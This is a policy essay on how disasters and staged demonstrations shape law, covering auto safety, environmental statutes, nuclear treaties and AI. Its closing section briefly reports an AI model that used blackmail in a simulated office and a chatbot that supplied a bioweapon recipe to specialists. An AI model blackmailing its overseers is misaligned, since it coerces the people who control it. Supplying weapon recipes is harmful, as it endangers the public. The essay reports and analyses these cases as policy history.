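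Astral Codex Ten overstates Nader's role when it credits him with starting the new era of car regulation "almost single-handedly". Haddon and the Cornell researchers supplied the diagnosis, Roberts had already obtained a partial law, and Johnson and Ribicoff controlled the bill. Johnson then chose Haddon to run the new agency. Nader turned a technical literature into an accusation that the public could follow, and he was ready when his opponent made a blunder that Nader could not have planned. Without him, Congress would probably still have passed a traffic safety law in 1966 or soon after, but a weaker one that left more to officials' discretion.

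The case matches what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. Four large manufacturers stood to bear the costs, while nearly everyone who travelled by car would benefit. GM's detectives gave Nader the kind of scandal that Wilson thought could get such a law passed despite industry opposition. However, the match is weaker evidence for Wilson's theory than it seems, because he had auto safety in mind when he described the category, so the case should be expected to fit.

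A Senate report estimated that one American worker in six depended on making, supplying or servicing vehicles, so carmakers could argue that regulation would hurt ordinary families. If accepted, that argument would have moved the issue into a different cell of Wilson's table. But in 1966 no member of Congress voted against the safety bill in the recorded votes on final passage.

### What the agency did with its powers

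Congress had told the new agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to base its first standards on existing ones, which made the early deadlines achievable. Several of them dealt with hazards Nader had listed in 1959. NHTSA later estimated that technologies associated with its steering-assembly standard saved 2,634 lives in 2002, and that those associated with its door-lock standard saved 1,396.

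The agency had more trouble when it tried to make companies develop equipment they would not otherwise have built. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable. Little such evidence existed for equipment that nobody yet had to install, and manufacturers could sue before anyone had tried to comply.

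One of these defeats led to the seat-belt interlock, a device that prevented a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. NHTSA had wanted "passive" protection, such as airbags, that worked without the occupants doing anything. It at first opposed the interlock, which Lee Iacocca of Ford championed, and included it as an option only after Ford officials met President Nixon. In 1972 a federal court rejected the test procedure for the passive devices, but its objection did not apply to the interlock. Carmakers therefore installed interlocks in their 1974 models.

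Drivers hated the seat-belt interlocks and complained to Congress in large numbers. In October 1974, about a year after the first cars with interlocks went on sale, Congress barred regulators from requiring them, or warning buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. Supporters had estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. Congress also gave itself a veto over certain future safety rules, a type of power that the Supreme Court later held unconstitutional.

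Wilson's theory would predict the reversal, even though the statute's purpose and the number of deaths had changed little since 1966. The 1966 act appeared to burden only four companies, while the interlock slightly burdened every driver every morning, and no scandal discredited the objectors. The reversal also resembles Downs's third stage, in which people discover what they will have to give up for a remedy.

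The same 1974 law strengthened NHTSA's power over recalls, which Congress had added to the 1966 act almost as an afterthought. It required manufacturers to repair recalled cars for free and let the agency demand documents and inspect factories. Courts also helped the agency by accepting that repeated failures of a safety-related part could amount to a defect, even if the agency couldn't explain the failures or point to an injury. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

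Mashaw and Harfst concluded from this that American legal culture had turned the agency away from rules and towards recalls. The change mattered because a rule can make a whole generation of cars safer, while a recall repairs a fault in particular models. A federal survey published in 2008 attributed only 130 of 5,471 crashes to the vehicle's condition, and some of those involved poor maintenance rather than a defect. When the agency returned to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

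Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He agreed that the number of final rules had fallen, from an average of 49 a year in the agency's first decade to 19 a year in its second. But he found that it had continued to issue substantial regulation, and that recalls had not increased after its court cases. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules misses how little most of them did. In 2004 NHTSA could link only ten of its 43 active standards for cars and light trucks to lives saved, and all ten dated from 1974 or earlier. To judge whether the agency carried out the ambitions of 1966, it is better to count lives saved than pages of regulation.

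NHTSA calculated that the death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002. Without the safety technologies it studied, it estimated that the 2002 rate would have been 2.18, or 74% higher. Nearly three-quarters of the fall would thus have happened anyway, through changes in roads, drivers and behaviour. The law wasn't responsible for all the lives the technologies saved, because carmakers had voluntarily introduced each of the passenger-car technologies before a standard required it, and much of the later gain came from laws that made people wear their seat belts.

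### Self-driving cars

The 1966 act still shapes the regulation of self-driving cars, because many federal standards assume a human driver. A company that wants to sell large numbers of cars without pedals or a steering wheel needs an exemption or a change in the rules. The main bills in Congress have therefore been written to make deployment easier, though they usually include some safety requirements.

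The House passed such a bill in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved a companion, the AV START Act, the following month. Senator Dianne Feinstein and several other Democrats held it up, arguing that the technology was not ready. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had never correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

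Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. In Washington, the AV START Act never reached a vote in the full Senate and expired with that Congress in January 2019. The death gave senators who already had doubts a vivid reason to keep objecting, but it did not lead to a federal law requiring safer self-driving cars. By July 2023 such bills had been stalled for more than six years, as Hawkins reported in *Driverless car legislation is still stuck in neutral in the US*.

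These outcomes are less contradictory than they look. Opponents of the permissive bill only had to delay it, whereas supporters of a protective law would have had to get it through every step in Congress. When the scandal broke in 1966, the president and two committee chairmen already backed a protective bill, but nobody with comparable power backed one in 2018.

California's response to Cruise, a robotaxi company that GM controlled, shows how much faster an institution can act with powers it already has. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.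 According to the department, Cruise had not initially shown it video of the dragging. The suspension "effectively ended" Cruise's robotaxi business, according to an article on TechYes, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024. As in 1966, the company's treatment of its critics and regulators hurt it at least as much as the vehicle did.

At the end of 2026, the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on self-driving cars. The leading bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set safety standards, displace state laws and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her name from the bill and voted no, but still expected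 an eventual bipartisan agreement.

Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that would require manufacturers to document that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a person on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children, as Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The full House had not passed the bill when they wrote in June, despite the title. In early November, Davis (2026) argued in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that Congress should abandon the bill.

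Meanwhile, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars after some drove at speed through construction zones, and its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. In July Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrow bill to set minimum standards for how self-driving cars behave around emergency crews. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged that Congress was unlikely to pass a broader framework for passenger vehicles before the session ended, and noted that neither party had settled its position on jobs or on overriding state laws.

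Concern about jobs may now influence driverless-car law more than crashes do. Unions representing drivers helped block permissive proposals in at least eight states in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). In Wilson's terms, this is closer to interest-group politics than to the fight of 1966, because professional drivers are an organised group with a great deal to lose and can stop a bill without a scandal or an accident.

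Federal protection may come instead from the powers Congress granted in 1966. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to set tests for how self-driving cars behave on the road and to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency is also removing older rules that hinder the companies. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab.

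## Which environmental disasters produced law, and which did not?

Congress passed several of the main American environmental statutes within a few years of a well-known disaster. Other disasters led to no major law, and the record is misleading without them. They include earlier fires on Ohio's Cuyahoga River, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*.

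### The Cuyahoga River fire

On 22 June 1969, oil and debris floating on the Cuyahoga River caught fire under two railway bridges in Cleveland. Adler (2002), in *Fables of the Cuyahoga*, checked the usual account of the fire against Cleveland's newspapers and other local records and found much of it wrong. In that account, pictures of the burning river shocked the country and Congress responded with the Clean Water Act of 1972. A Supreme Court justice repeated a version of it in a 2001 dissent.

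Firefighters brought the fire under control within half an hour, and it did about $50,000 of damage. The Cleveland Plain Dealer ran five paragraphs on an inside page. No photographer or television crew arrived in time to record the flames. The famous photograph that Time magazine printed on 1 August shows an earlier fire on the same river, in November 1952.

The 1952 fire was much worse. It wrecked a shipyard, caused between $500,000 and $1.5 million in damage and made banner headlines in Cleveland. Adler also records a fire in 1912 that killed five men and one in 1936 that burned for five days. Rivers in Baltimore, Buffalo and Dearborn, Michigan, caught fire too. None of these fires led to a federal pollution law.

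People at the time mostly saw a burning river as a problem of fire protection and shipping. In 1936 the Cleveland Press worried that the city lacked adequate fire services for the riverfront, and paid little attention to why the water was flammable. After the 1952 fire, business leaders asked the city to remove the hazard. As late as 1957 the US Army Corps of Engineers said the river was in "exceptionally good" shape, because ships could reach all the docks.

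By 1969 far more Americans regarded pollution itself as the problem. Cleveland also had a mayor, Carl Stokes, who wanted outside help because the city could not stop discharges that Ohio's permits allowed and had no power over its suburbs. Local firefighters considered the fire unremarkable, but Stokes used it as evidence for the case he was already making. The day after the fire, he led reporters on a tour of the area, and in 1970 he testified to a Senate subcommittee on water pollution.

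Cleveland's voters had approved $100 million of borrowing for the clean-up by two to one in November 1968, seven months before the fire, so the fire did not start the clean-up either. Adler also suggests that the river was already past its worst, but the evidence for that is thinner. A newspaper reported fish in 1959, but another called the river "filthier than ever" in 1962, and a federal report in October 1968 listed it among the most polluted in the country. Adler concedes that comprehensive data are lacking. He also uses the history to question whether federal control was necessary, which is more debatable than his correction of the story about the fire.

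### Santa Barbara and the laws of 1970–72

The Santa Barbara oil spill of January 1969 is more likely to have changed federal law. Oil from a Union Oil well spread onto the beaches of a prosperous town, and the leak lasted long enough for television crews to film it. Residents quickly formed a campaign group called Get Oil Out.

Two laws followed within 15 months. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The Water Quality Improvement Act of April 1970 made the owners of ships and offshore facilities pay for cleaning up oil, up to a limit.

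Neither idea was new. Senator Henry Jackson's committee had published a paper on a national environmental policy in 1968, and Congress had been debating liability for oil spills since the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Congress had also spent years building a federal role in pollution control. *Regulation to the Rescue*, lecture notes on the historian William Cronon's website, lists clean air laws from 1963, 1965 and 1967 and a water quality law from 1965, and points out that many of the period's environmental laws came before the surge of public concern in 1969–70. Most of these early pollution laws left the main responsibility with the states, but they created staff, committees and a record of what had not worked.

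The two most expensive laws came later. Nixon signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on December 31, 1970. The Clean Water Act became law in October 1972, when Congress overrode Nixon's veto. That was 40 months after the Cuyahoga fire, so the fire was at most one influence among many.

### Competition for credit and the search for one standard

The steel, car and coal industries failed to defeat the environmental laws, although Wilson's logic suggests that organised industries should win such fights in normal times. The economist Mancur Olson had given part of the reason they usually win in 1965: people can enjoy cleaner air without helping to pay for the campaign.

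*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), by E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, gives disasters only a small part in its explanation of environmental law. It begins with industry's interest in federal law. California set its own emission standards for cars in the 1960s, and other states considered doing the same. Carmakers had opposed regulation, but they preferred one federal standard to many state ones. Congress authorised national standards in 1965 and in 1967 overrode state standards for new cars, except California's. Coal producers also sought federal protection from strict local limits on sulphur. Both industries helped to establish federal authority that politicians could later use against them.

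In the theory's next step, politicians compete for credit. Nixon expected Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading Democrat on pollution, to be his opponent in 1972. If each man most wanted to be the tougher of the two, next preferred that both propose moderate bills, then that both propose strict ones, and least wanted to look weak beside a strict rival, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better with a strict bill whatever the other did, so both would end up supporting stricter legislation than they would have chosen together.

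Nixon proposed national air quality standards in February 1970. In May, a study group working for Ralph Nader accused Senator Edmund Muskie of being soft on polluters. Muskie's committee then wrote a bill that required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, although nobody had shown that they could do it. The Senate passed the bill 73–0.

The weakness of environmental groups may have made the laws stricter. *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (1998), by Duke University law professor Schroeder, summarises this part of the theory. The groups were still new to politics and lacked the standing to tell the public that a moderate bill was good enough, so a politician who compromised could not use their approval as a defence.

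Competition for credit works only if voters care. Schroeder uses a standard formula for the reward a person gets from voting:

R = pb − c + d

Here p is the chance that the vote decides the election, b is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, c is the cost of voting, and d is the satisfaction of voting for its own sake. In a national election p is close to zero, so even a large benefit from clean air gives people little reason to go to the polls. But people who are going to vote anyway need only prefer the candidate with the better environmental record, and a politician can win them over without any organisation.

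That bloc may have been large. Membership of seven national conservation groups rose from 124,000 in 1960 to 819,000 in 1969, and eleven groups had 1.1 million members by 1972. If four times that number were willing to vote on the issue, Schroeder calculates, they would have made up 5–7% of the electorate. The multiplier of four is only an illustration, though one survey found that 15% of people would probably reject a candidate whose environmental views they disagreed with. Schroeder mainly argues against the view that these laws came from a "republican moment", in which citizens put the common good ahead of their own interests. He does not claim to have refuted that view, and he admits that he has not explained why industry failed to block the laws.

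Some companies may not have wanted to block these laws. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that states with serious air pollution were already regulating it, which put their factories at a disadvantage. A federal minimum imposed costs on less polluted states that were competing for the same jobs, so companies and workers in the old industrial regions had reason to support it. The Clean Water Act also offered cities federal money for sewage treatment. Elliott and his colleagues instead emphasise companies trying to escape differing state rules. Both mechanisms could have operated, but regional competition changes slowly, so it does little to explain why Congress acted in 1970 and not in 1967 or 1973.

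The Santa Barbara oil spill and the Cuyahoga River fire may still have mattered by increasing the number of voters Nixon and Muskie were competing for. Their rivalry better explains why the 1970 Clean Air Act was so strict, since neither disaster involved car exhaust.

### Love Canal, Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez*

Residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that they were living around an old chemical dump. Hooker Chemical had buried about 21,000 tons of waste there before selling the land to the local school board for one dollar in 1953. The danger had built up over decades, so the case resembles a disclosure more than an accident. It became national news in August 1978, when the state and then President Carter declared an emergency.

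Lois Gibbs, a resident with no political experience, organised her neighbours and kept the story in the news for two years. In May 1980 residents held two federal officials inside a house for several hours to demand relocation, and President Carter declared a second emergency two days later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted money and authority to clean up abandoned dumps, publicised leaking sites in other states. A 1976 law regulated current waste but did little about old sites, and Congress had already considered funds to pay for oil and chemical spills.

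The chemical industry objected to paying a tax for pollution that particular companies had caused. In November 1980, Ronald Reagan won the presidency and Republicans won the Senate. Supporters had only weeks before the policy window closed, so they accepted a weaker bill. They cut the proposed fund from about $4 billion to $1.6 billion and dropped its provisions for oil spills and victim compensation. Carter signed the Superfund law on 11 December, 28 months after the first emergency.

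In December 1984, toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, which it had presented as safe. In August 1985, a leak of another chemical at Institute sent about 135 people to hospital, which made the Bhopal disaster seem relevant to Americans.

Unions and environmental groups had been campaigning for a "right to know" about dangerous chemicals, and New Jersey had passed a right-to-know law in 1983. The taxes that paid for Superfund were also due to expire in September 1985, so Congress already had a bill to pass, and advocates added their proposal to it. Chemical companies were willing to help communities plan for emergencies but resisted publishing their routine emissions, and one House vote on the reporting requirement passed by only 212 to 211. Reagan signed the law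 in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. It required factories to disclose their toxic releases but did not require them to use safer processes. Congress did not order federal rules to prevent chemical accidents until 1990.

The *Exxon Valdez* tanker struck a reef off Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been considering a comprehensive oil spill law for nearly 15 years. The main dispute was whether the federal law should override state laws that imposed greater liability. Oil and shipping companies wanted a uniform limit, and many House members agreed. Senators from coastal states, including George Mitchell of Maine, refused to accept one.

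Television showed oil-soaked otters and seabirds for weeks after the Exxon Valdez spill, and three more spills occurred in American waters within two days in June 1989. In November, the House gave up its attempt to override state law. Both chambers passed the final bill without a dissenting vote, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. The act raised liability limits, left state laws in place and required new tankers to have double hulls. Industry's preference for a single standard had helped produce the air laws of the 1960s, but disagreement over it had held up the oil spill bill for years. The Exxon Valdez spill made industry's position much harder to defend.

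### Three Mile Island and other shocks without a major law

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. About 140,000 people left the area, although the plant released little radiation.

The Three Mile Island accident met every condition in Birkland's definition of a focusing event, yet Congress passed no major nuclear safety statute. The House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits. In 1980 Congress added emergency planning requirements to a law authorising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. The commission itself made most of the changes, tightening its rules on operator training, control rooms and evacuation. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute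 of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979.

No statute followed, partly because the commission already had the power to act and partly because the accident supported two opposite conclusions. Critics said the country had narrowly escaped a catastrophe. The industry replied that the containment building had worked, and it could point to the lack of immediate deaths.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed for 87 days. The House voted 209 to 193 for a bill to tighten drilling safety and remove the limit on companies' liability for damages, but the Senate never voted on it. Senators from oil-producing states argued that unlimited liability would drive smaller companies out of the Gulf, and BP's promise of a $20 billion compensation fund reduced the pressure to change the law. Regulators reorganised themselves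 and wrote new drilling rules. In 2012 Congress directed most of the fines to the Gulf states, which was popular there and cost the rest of the industry nothing.

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and officials decided to burn the chemical to avoid an explosion. Ohio's two senators, Republican J. D. Vance and Democrat Sherrod Brown, introduced a rail safety bill within a month. A Senate committee approved it that May. Railways and many Republicans objected to its cost and to its requirement for two-person crews, and the bill expired in January 2025 without a vote in the full Senate.

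| Event | Result and delay | Proposal already available | Main advocates | Main opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuyahoga fire, 1952 | No federal law | Local fire and oil controls | Shippers and local businesses | Companies that did not cooperate with fire officials |
| Santa Barbara spill, 1969 | Environmental policy act, 11 months; oil liability law, 14 months | Jackson's policy paper; oil liability bills | Jackson, Muskie, local residents | Oil and shipping companies, on liability |
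| Cuyahoga fire, 1969 | Clean Water Act, 40 months | Earlier federal water laws | Muskie, Stokes, environmental groups | Nixon, over cost; industry |
| Love Canal, 1978 | Superfund, 28 months | Spill-fund bills | Gibbs, the EPA | Chemical and oil companies |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Agency rules; no major statute | Permit moratorium | Anti-nuclear groups | Nuclear industry |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Right-to-know law, 22 months | State right-to-know laws | Unions, environmental groups | Chemical companies |
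| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 17 months | Bills dating from the mid-1970s | Coastal senators, environmental groups | Oil and shipping companies |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Agency rules; law on use of fines, 26 months | Liability bill | House Democrats, environmental groups | Oil companies, oil-state senators |
| East Palestine, 2023 | Rail safety bill expired | Long-standing union proposals | Vance, Brown, rail unions | Railways, many Republicans |

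Every event that led to a major statute had a proposal or precedent behind it, but so did most of the events that didn't. A ready proposal therefore seems close to necessary but far from sufficient. The amount of damage is also a poor predictor of legislation. The larger of the two Cuyahoga fires produced less legislation than the smaller one, and the same was true of the two oil spills, one from a tanker and one from drilling.

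The state of existing law better predicts which disasters produced new law. Before Superfund, nobody had clear authority and money to clean up abandoned dumps, and before 1990, liability for oil spills was scattered across several statutes. Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon happened in industries that already had a federal regulator, so officials could respond without Congress. The Oil Pollution Act also already provided a way to make BP pay, which removed one of the best arguments for a new law. East Palestine fits this pattern less well, because supporters of the rail safety bill wanted requirements that the railway regulator had not imposed, and they lost to a well-organised industry. Nine events are too few to support a firm rule, and even those that produced no law attracted far more attention than most accidents do.

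### Why organised communities matter

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents more systematically. He used testimony at congressional hearings to measure which problems Congress was discussing and whether witnesses favoured existing policy. In the model, as described in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the attention a disaster receives depends on news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and the tone of what they say about policy.

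The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Witnesses who mentioned a specific earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief. Those who didn't talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress created in 1977 to fund research and promote safer building. In hurricane hearings, witnesses talked mainly about relief whether or not they mentioned a specific hurricane.

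Birkland attributes the difference to who was ready to use the event to press for policy. Seismologists and engineers had a programme to defend and a list of improvements to request, and they kept working on prevention between earthquakes. Forecasters and relief officials worked on hurricanes, but no comparable group pressed Congress for measures to reduce the damage. A large hurricane could therefore bring billions of dollars in aid but leave other coastal towns as exposed as before.

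Oil spills and nuclear accidents both involved organised communities, but the politics differed. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmentalists and fishing communities could show the public visible harm, and the oil industry had little to say in reply. On nuclear power, committed experts and campaigners on both sides disagreed over what an accident without visible casualties proved. Organisation helps an event lead to policy change, but two well-matched sides can produce a stalemate.

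This evidence is limited because testimony shows what Congress discusses rather than what it enacts, and committee chairs choose most of the witnesses. Causation may also run both ways, since a federal earthquake programme pays for some of the researchers who later defend it. Even so, the finding helps explain the Cuyahoga case. In 1952 the people organised around the river were mostly its industrial users, while by 1969 a national environmental movement was looking for examples of pollution.

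### When disasters lead to treaties

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 led to two international treaties within five months, even though such agreements need the consent of many governments. One requires countries to give prompt notice of a nuclear accident that could affect others. The other sets up arrangements for emergency assistance.

The need for the first treaty was obvious because the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation, and fallout reached much of Europe. Governments could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff had both nuclear and legal expertise. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, but it might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments. The IAEA had also published non-binding guidelines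 on emergency assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985, so negotiators could turn existing texts into treaties.

Governments also agreed quickly because the treaties required little of them. Warning a neighbour costs far less than rebuilding a reactor. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants themselves took until 1994, and it leaves detailed standards to each government.

The ozone case shows how a discovery can matter even when it comes late. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments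 agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs before the end of the century.

The ozone hole made the danger easy to picture, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the negotiations were not based on the hole. Industry's change of position probably mattered more. In 1986 the main American industry alliance accepted international limits, and so did DuPont, the largest producer. A lawsuit was pushing the EPA to regulate them at home, and they did not want restrictions that their foreign competitors escaped. DuPont also had the means to develop substitutes. Elliott and his colleagues found similar reasoning behind the car industry's support for federal standards.

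Negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol so that governments could tighten it as evidence and substitutes improved. In 1990, they agreed to phase out the main CFCs and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, to melt down. The disaster received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA's members responded that September with a non-binding action plan. Most of the contamination on land stayed inside Japan, and treaties on notification and assistance already existed. The obvious remaining gap was the safety of older reactors, and fixing that would cost far more.

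In 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 nuclear safety treaty so that countries would have to design new reactors to prevent long-term contamination outside the plant, and use the same goal to guide improvements to old ones. The United States, Russia and other countries opposed a binding amendment. American officials argued that ratifying one would take years and could leave countries under different obligations. In February 2015 the treaty's members settled for a legally non-binding declaration of similar principles.

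## Can a staged demonstration change what officials do?

Since 2017, people who worry about AI have tried to persuade officials without waiting for an accident, by showing them a film about killer drones, a box of test tubes, cloned voices, and an AI model that used blackmail in a simulated office. These demonstrations usually win attention, but it is hard to trace a statute to any of them. The best candidate for a binding result is the biological part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and President Trump revoked that order less than 15 months later.

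### A film at the weapons talks

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released the short film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the film, unidentified attackers target politicians and students with palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. Campaigners screened it in Geneva the same week that government experts held their first formal meeting on autonomous weapons, under a UN convention on conventional arms.

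The subject was already on the agenda when the film was screened. A coalition of campaign groups had formed by 2013, governments began informal talks in 2014, and in 2016 they agreed to set up the expert group. That group works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty, and few of the millions of people who watched *Slaughterbots* had any influence over a government that objected to a ban. In 2019 the group adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. In November 2023, six years after the screening, governments were still only asking it to draft elements of a possible agreement and report back in 2026.

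A fictional film also invites argument about whether its story is plausible. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected that defences against small drones existed and that terrorists could already get the underlying technology. Such disputes are hard to settle because, as Bareis and Bächle point out in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, it is often unclear which technologies the term "autonomous weapons" covers and what they can do.

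Fiction may mostly affect people who already like it. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research, describes a survey of 1,000 Americans on killer robots. Before asking about autonomous weapons, the researchers asked half of the respondents which science fiction films they had seen. They asked the other half afterwards. Being reminded of the films first affected only people who already consumed a lot of science fiction. Diplomats watching a campaign film could react differently from Americans remembering Hollywood films, but the result is not encouraging for campaigners who want to reach sceptics.

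### A senator's cloned voice

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing audio that imitated his voice and warned about technology outpacing regulation. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio. People in the room chuckled, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator's Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023).

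The hearing was already scheduled, so the recording cannot have caused it. The recording also had little to do with the remedies senators discussed. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) records that members of both parties considered a national AI regulator, which the witness, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, supported. A fake voice is a good argument for rules on impersonation, but only an indirect argument for a new agency.

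Blumenthal later produced a framework for legislation and hoped to present a bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. More than three years after the hearing, he was still pressing for a vote on an AI bill.

Voice cloning had a quicker effect at the FCC than in the Senate. The FCC ruled on AI voices soon after Steve Kramer's fake Biden call, which deceived real voters. Blumenthal, by contrast, had agreed to his own impersonation, and nobody was fooled for long. But the FCC was already prepared to act and might have ruled quickly after a good demonstration too, so the comparison doesn't show that only real harm gets officials to act.

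### Test tubes at the White House

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a small black box onto the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI might help people make biological weapons. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could in principle cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). An online essay, *How to solve AI biosecurity*, dates the visit to the spring, some months before Biden's order.

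Later reporting gave a different account of who had prepared the box. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned ChatGPT and filled the tubes, and a colleague took them to the meeting. In both accounts, a specialist questioned the chatbot and could judge its answers, so the box suggested that a specialist could get the information and materials easily. It did not show that a novice could, or that anyone could turn the contents into a working weapon.

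Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, picked out its main provisions on biology:

- Developers had to report models trained on biological data to the government at a lower threshold of computing power than other models.
- The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI could increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and recommend any regulation it thought necessary.
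- The order asked the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies.
- The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of custom-made DNA, and researchers with federal funding could then buy only from companies that followed it.

The screening provision was the most practical of these. Government advisers had recommended compulsory screening for nearly two decades, and the health department had published voluntary guidance in 2010. Most suppliers already screened customers' orders through an industry body. The order used federal research money to put pressure on the rest, so, as CSET noted, it would not apply to a lone attacker without a federal grant.

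The timing is consistent with the box having influenced the order, and Hersman and Nelson (2026) write in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that it "sent a powerful message" to security officials. But officials were hearing the same warning from other people. In July 2023, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. A reasonable guess is that the box made an old proposal seem more urgent, but nobody has published evidence that the White House would have left screening out of the order without it.

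The order also shows the weakness of acting by executive order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. He later asked for a revised screening framework, which was expected on 1 August 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. A year after that date, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had delayed replacing the Biden-era directives. According to three former officials, at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The officials who had seen the test tubes had presumably left by then too. Supporters of compulsory screening now want a statute.

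A published experiment can outlast a change of government more easily than a private White House meeting can, because any senator's staff can look up the experiment later. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) released a letter to the White House science office that referred to Biden's order and cited two experiments from scientific journals. One, from 2022, concerned the misuse of drug-discovery software, and the other, from 2025, tested whether DNA screening could cope with AI tools that design proteins.

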